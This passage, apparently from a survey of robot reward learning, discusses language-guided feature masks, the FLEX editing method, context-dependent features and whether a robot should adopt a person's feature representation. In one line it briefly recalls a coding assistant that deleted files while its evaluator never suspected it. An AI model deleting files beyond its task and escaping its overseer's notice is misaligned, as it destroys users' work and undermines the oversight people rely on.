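Here s^(j) is the state s with random noise added to its j-th number. Suppose the arm keeps away from both the laptop and the person in every demonstration. A reward for avoiding the laptop and a reward for avoiding the person then fit equally well, so L_IRL gives no reason to prefer either. If the mask marks the person's position as irrelevant, adding noise to that position changes any reward that depends on it, which raises the penalty. The learner therefore favours the reward for avoiding the laptop. If the mask is wrong, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh the penalty.

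The researchers simulated people with 242 different preferences over five features. An earlier method that used the instructions without masks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Deleting the masked numbers worked well when the masks were correct but poorly when the language model supplied them. Two experts then recorded 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm. The researchers measured how much true reward the robot lost by choosing trajectories with the learned reward. Compared with the earlier method, correct masks reduced this loss by 59.4%. Masks from the language model reduced it by 44.8%, about a quarter less, because some of them were wrong.

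People often say only "Stay away" without naming the object. In these cases, Hwang and colleagues give a second language model, GPT-5, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and ask it what the person meant. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The clarified instructions produced masks with fewer irrelevant numbers (precision rose from 0.53 to 0.71) but did not help them keep more of the relevant ones (recall was 0.91 before and 0.88 after).

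Comparing a demonstration with the shortest path assumes that the person knew about that path. Someone who walks around a block because they missed the gap in it also departs from the shortest path. If they say "Stay away" about something else, the language model may attribute the detour to whatever object was near the gap, misreading both the detour and the remark.

### Editing a list of features

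*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language to revise a robot's features over a series of corrections. Its method, FLEX, is based on the observation that a list of features can lack a relevant feature, contain an irrelevant one, or describe a relevant one too narrowly. When the person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds a feature for distance from the laptop, broadens it to all electronics, and removes the feature for distance from a wooden bowl. The model also writes the code for the new features, and demonstrations then determine the feature weights.

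In simulated grid tasks, the researchers compared FLEX with three simpler ways of using a language model. The table shows the true reward each achieved, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best.

| Method | Only broadening needed | All three edits needed |
|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Adds features only | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a long list and removes features | 0.70 | 0.83 |
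| Rewrites the list in one step | 0.72 | 0.78 |

In a test where a simulated robot arm received five corrections in a row, FLEX learned the reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well when the objects changed. The other methods got worse as irrelevant features built up. Twelve people then typed their own corrections and rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than the method that only adds features (p = 0.006) and the one that only removes them (p = 0.031). They did not rate it significantly easier to use.

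The researchers assigned the preferences in this study and showed participants the ideal trajectory before they typed anything. Most people would share the preferences, which were to keep coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from tissues, and a bowling ball away from glass. A language model can guess such preferences without learning much about the individual, but the researchers acknowledge that it does badly with personal or counterintuitive ones. If the wooden bowl is an heirloom, a complaint about the laptop could make the robot stop tracking the bowl, although the person never said it was unimportant. Merker and colleagues take a similar risk when they let a language model remove features before the robot decides what to ask about.

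FLEX also does not use the information about strength in a correction. "Stay even further away from the laptop" refers to a feature the robot already has, so the correction changes nothing, and the robot has to learn the larger distance from demonstrations.

### How much people's features differ

The idea of a typical person looks weaker once features depend on context. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot passing a stove. The robot's distance from the stove is unimportant when the stove is off and becomes more important as the stove heats up, although the person's wish for safety stays the same. The paper replaces each feature φ_i(s) with a calibrated feature φ′_i(φ_i(s), s), which can depend on the rest of the state. If the stove is off, the calibrated distance feature should have the same value at every distance.

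To learn a feature, such as distance from the stove, the robot shows the person two states and asks in which state it better respects that feature. The person can also answer that the two are equal, so the robot learns where the feature makes no difference. In simulations, robots that had learned features this way reached the same accuracy with a tenth as many preference questions as robots that had learned a shared representation from preferences alone.

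Twelve people used the method to teach a robot how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on its sharpness, and how far to stay from a stove, depending on its heat. They rated the results significantly above the original features after only 25 questions, and their ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 questions. Six participants wanted roughly the same relationship between sharpness and distance from the person, and the other six wanted five different ones. Seven agreed on the relationship between heat and distance from the stove, and the other five each wanted a different variant. A representation that pools many people's answers, or that a language model derives from common sense, would have suited only about half of these participants. The study is small, but one might expect people to agree more about ordinary kitchen hazards than about most tasks.

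### Human-like representations and human values

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, argue more generally that a system whose representation resembles people's will learn human values faster and do less harm while it learns. They asked people to judge how similar described actions were to one another, and to rate the actions on aspects of value such as ethics, honesty and fairness. Several language models also judged the similarities. Simulated agents then chose actions repeatedly and received the human ratings as rewards. The agents generalised better and explored more safely when the similarities they used agreed more closely with people's judgements.

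The mechanism is plausible because an agent that represents lying to a friend and lying to a colleague as similar can learn to avoid both from one bad rating. An agent that groups actions by the length of their descriptions has to make each mistake before it learns to avoid it.

The correlation across language models is weaker evidence that human-likeness is the cause. The models also differ in size and training data, which could improve both their match to human similarity judgements and their ability to separate good actions from bad ones. The two human measures may also overlap, since people may call two actions similar partly because they disapprove of both, just as participants in the SIRL study could not fully separate similarity from preference. In that case, a representation that matches people's similarity judgements already contains some of their values, so it is less surprising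 that it helps an agent learn the rest.

The agents also received ratings directly, so they did not have to infer a reward from behaviour. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a human-like representation prevents the errors that false beliefs and omitted features cause in IRL.

### Whether to copy a person's features

The alignment objective treats φ_H as the target even if φ_H leaves out something important. If the driver does not represent ice, the best-aligned car has no feature for ice, and a car that has one scores λ lower. Leaving out ice helps the car interpret the driver, just as the learner that could not see notches in the maze example made the best inferences about people who missed them. But when the car itself drives, it is as likely as the driver to slide on ice and hit parked cars.

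One reply is to use different models for interpreting and acting. The learner first infers the reward as if it had the person's representation and beliefs, then plans with the real dynamics:

R̂ = argmax_R P(ζ | R, φ_H, T_H)

π = the best policy for R̂ under T

The car learns from the driver's behaviour around visible parked cars that a collision is very bad. It correctly models the driver as not taking the ice into account, so it learns nothing from the driver's path over it. When the car plans its own route, it predicts that ice leads to collisions and steers around it. The driver never asked for this but would approve. Internal-to-real transfer also relies on separating what a person wants from what they believe will happen, but it does so for single actions.

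Interpreting demonstrations correctly requires the learner to know the person's beliefs about how actions affect the world (T_H) as well as the person's features (φ_H). Feature traces, similarity questions and masks teach only the features. A robot with a perfectly aligned feature for distance from a hole would still have misread the detours taken by those of Elfie's helpers who wrongly believed the ground was slippery.

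The learner must also work out whether the person values a feature for itself or as a sign of something else. Suppose a person keeps plastic cups away from a stove whenever its warning lamp is on. As long as the lamp works, a reward that penalises being near a lit lamp and one that penalises being near a hot stove fit every demonstration equally well. If the bulb fails, a robot using the first reward could put a cup on a hot plate even if it has detected the heat, because that reward only penalises being near a lit lamp. An explanation such as "so the cup doesn't melt" helps more here than another demonstration because it shows that heat is what matters. As *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* notes, a spoken correction can convey why something matters as well as what matters.

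The reply fails completely for a feature that the person has never considered but would care about. In the ice example, the person's reward already covered collisions, and only the link from ice to collisions was missing. Suppose instead that someone teaches a robot to clean at night and thinks only about dirt and time. Loud cleaning takes two hours and quiet cleaning takes three, each hour has a reward of −1, and both leave the floor equally clean. The inferred reward has no term for noise, so the robot cleans loudly and gains one unit. But the neighbours have a newborn baby, and if the person had thought about it, they would have given the noise a reward of −5, making loud cleaning four units worse than quiet cleaning.

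A more accurate dynamics model does not help, because the robot may predict exactly how sound travels through the wall and still have no reason to avoid making noise. Better inference doesn't help either, because the person's behaviour never depended on noise and so contains no evidence about how bad the noise is. The same was true of the evaluator who never suspected the coding assistant of deleting files.

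The robot therefore has to teach the person about its own representation, which Bobu and colleagues describe as the reverse channel. It might show the person examples labelled with its features, such as two cleaning plans with the noise each would make next door. Bobu and colleagues suggest that alternating between the two directions of teaching could produce a shared representation that neither side had at the start, though they do not test this.

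Asking a person about features they have never considered is difficult because there are countless such features, and most of them don't matter. A robot could shorten the list by asking only about features on which its plan differs sharply from anything the person has done or seen. For example, a cleaning robot would need to ask about noise if it planned to run a louder machine at three in the morning, but not if it planned to clean as quietly as its owner always has.

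As with the laptop, the question may also create the preference it was meant to reveal. Once the person starts thinking about noise, φ_H changes, so the learner must interpret earlier demonstrations with the old representation and later ones with the new. Otherwise, it will treat last month's loud vacuuming as evidence that the person doesn't mind waking the baby.
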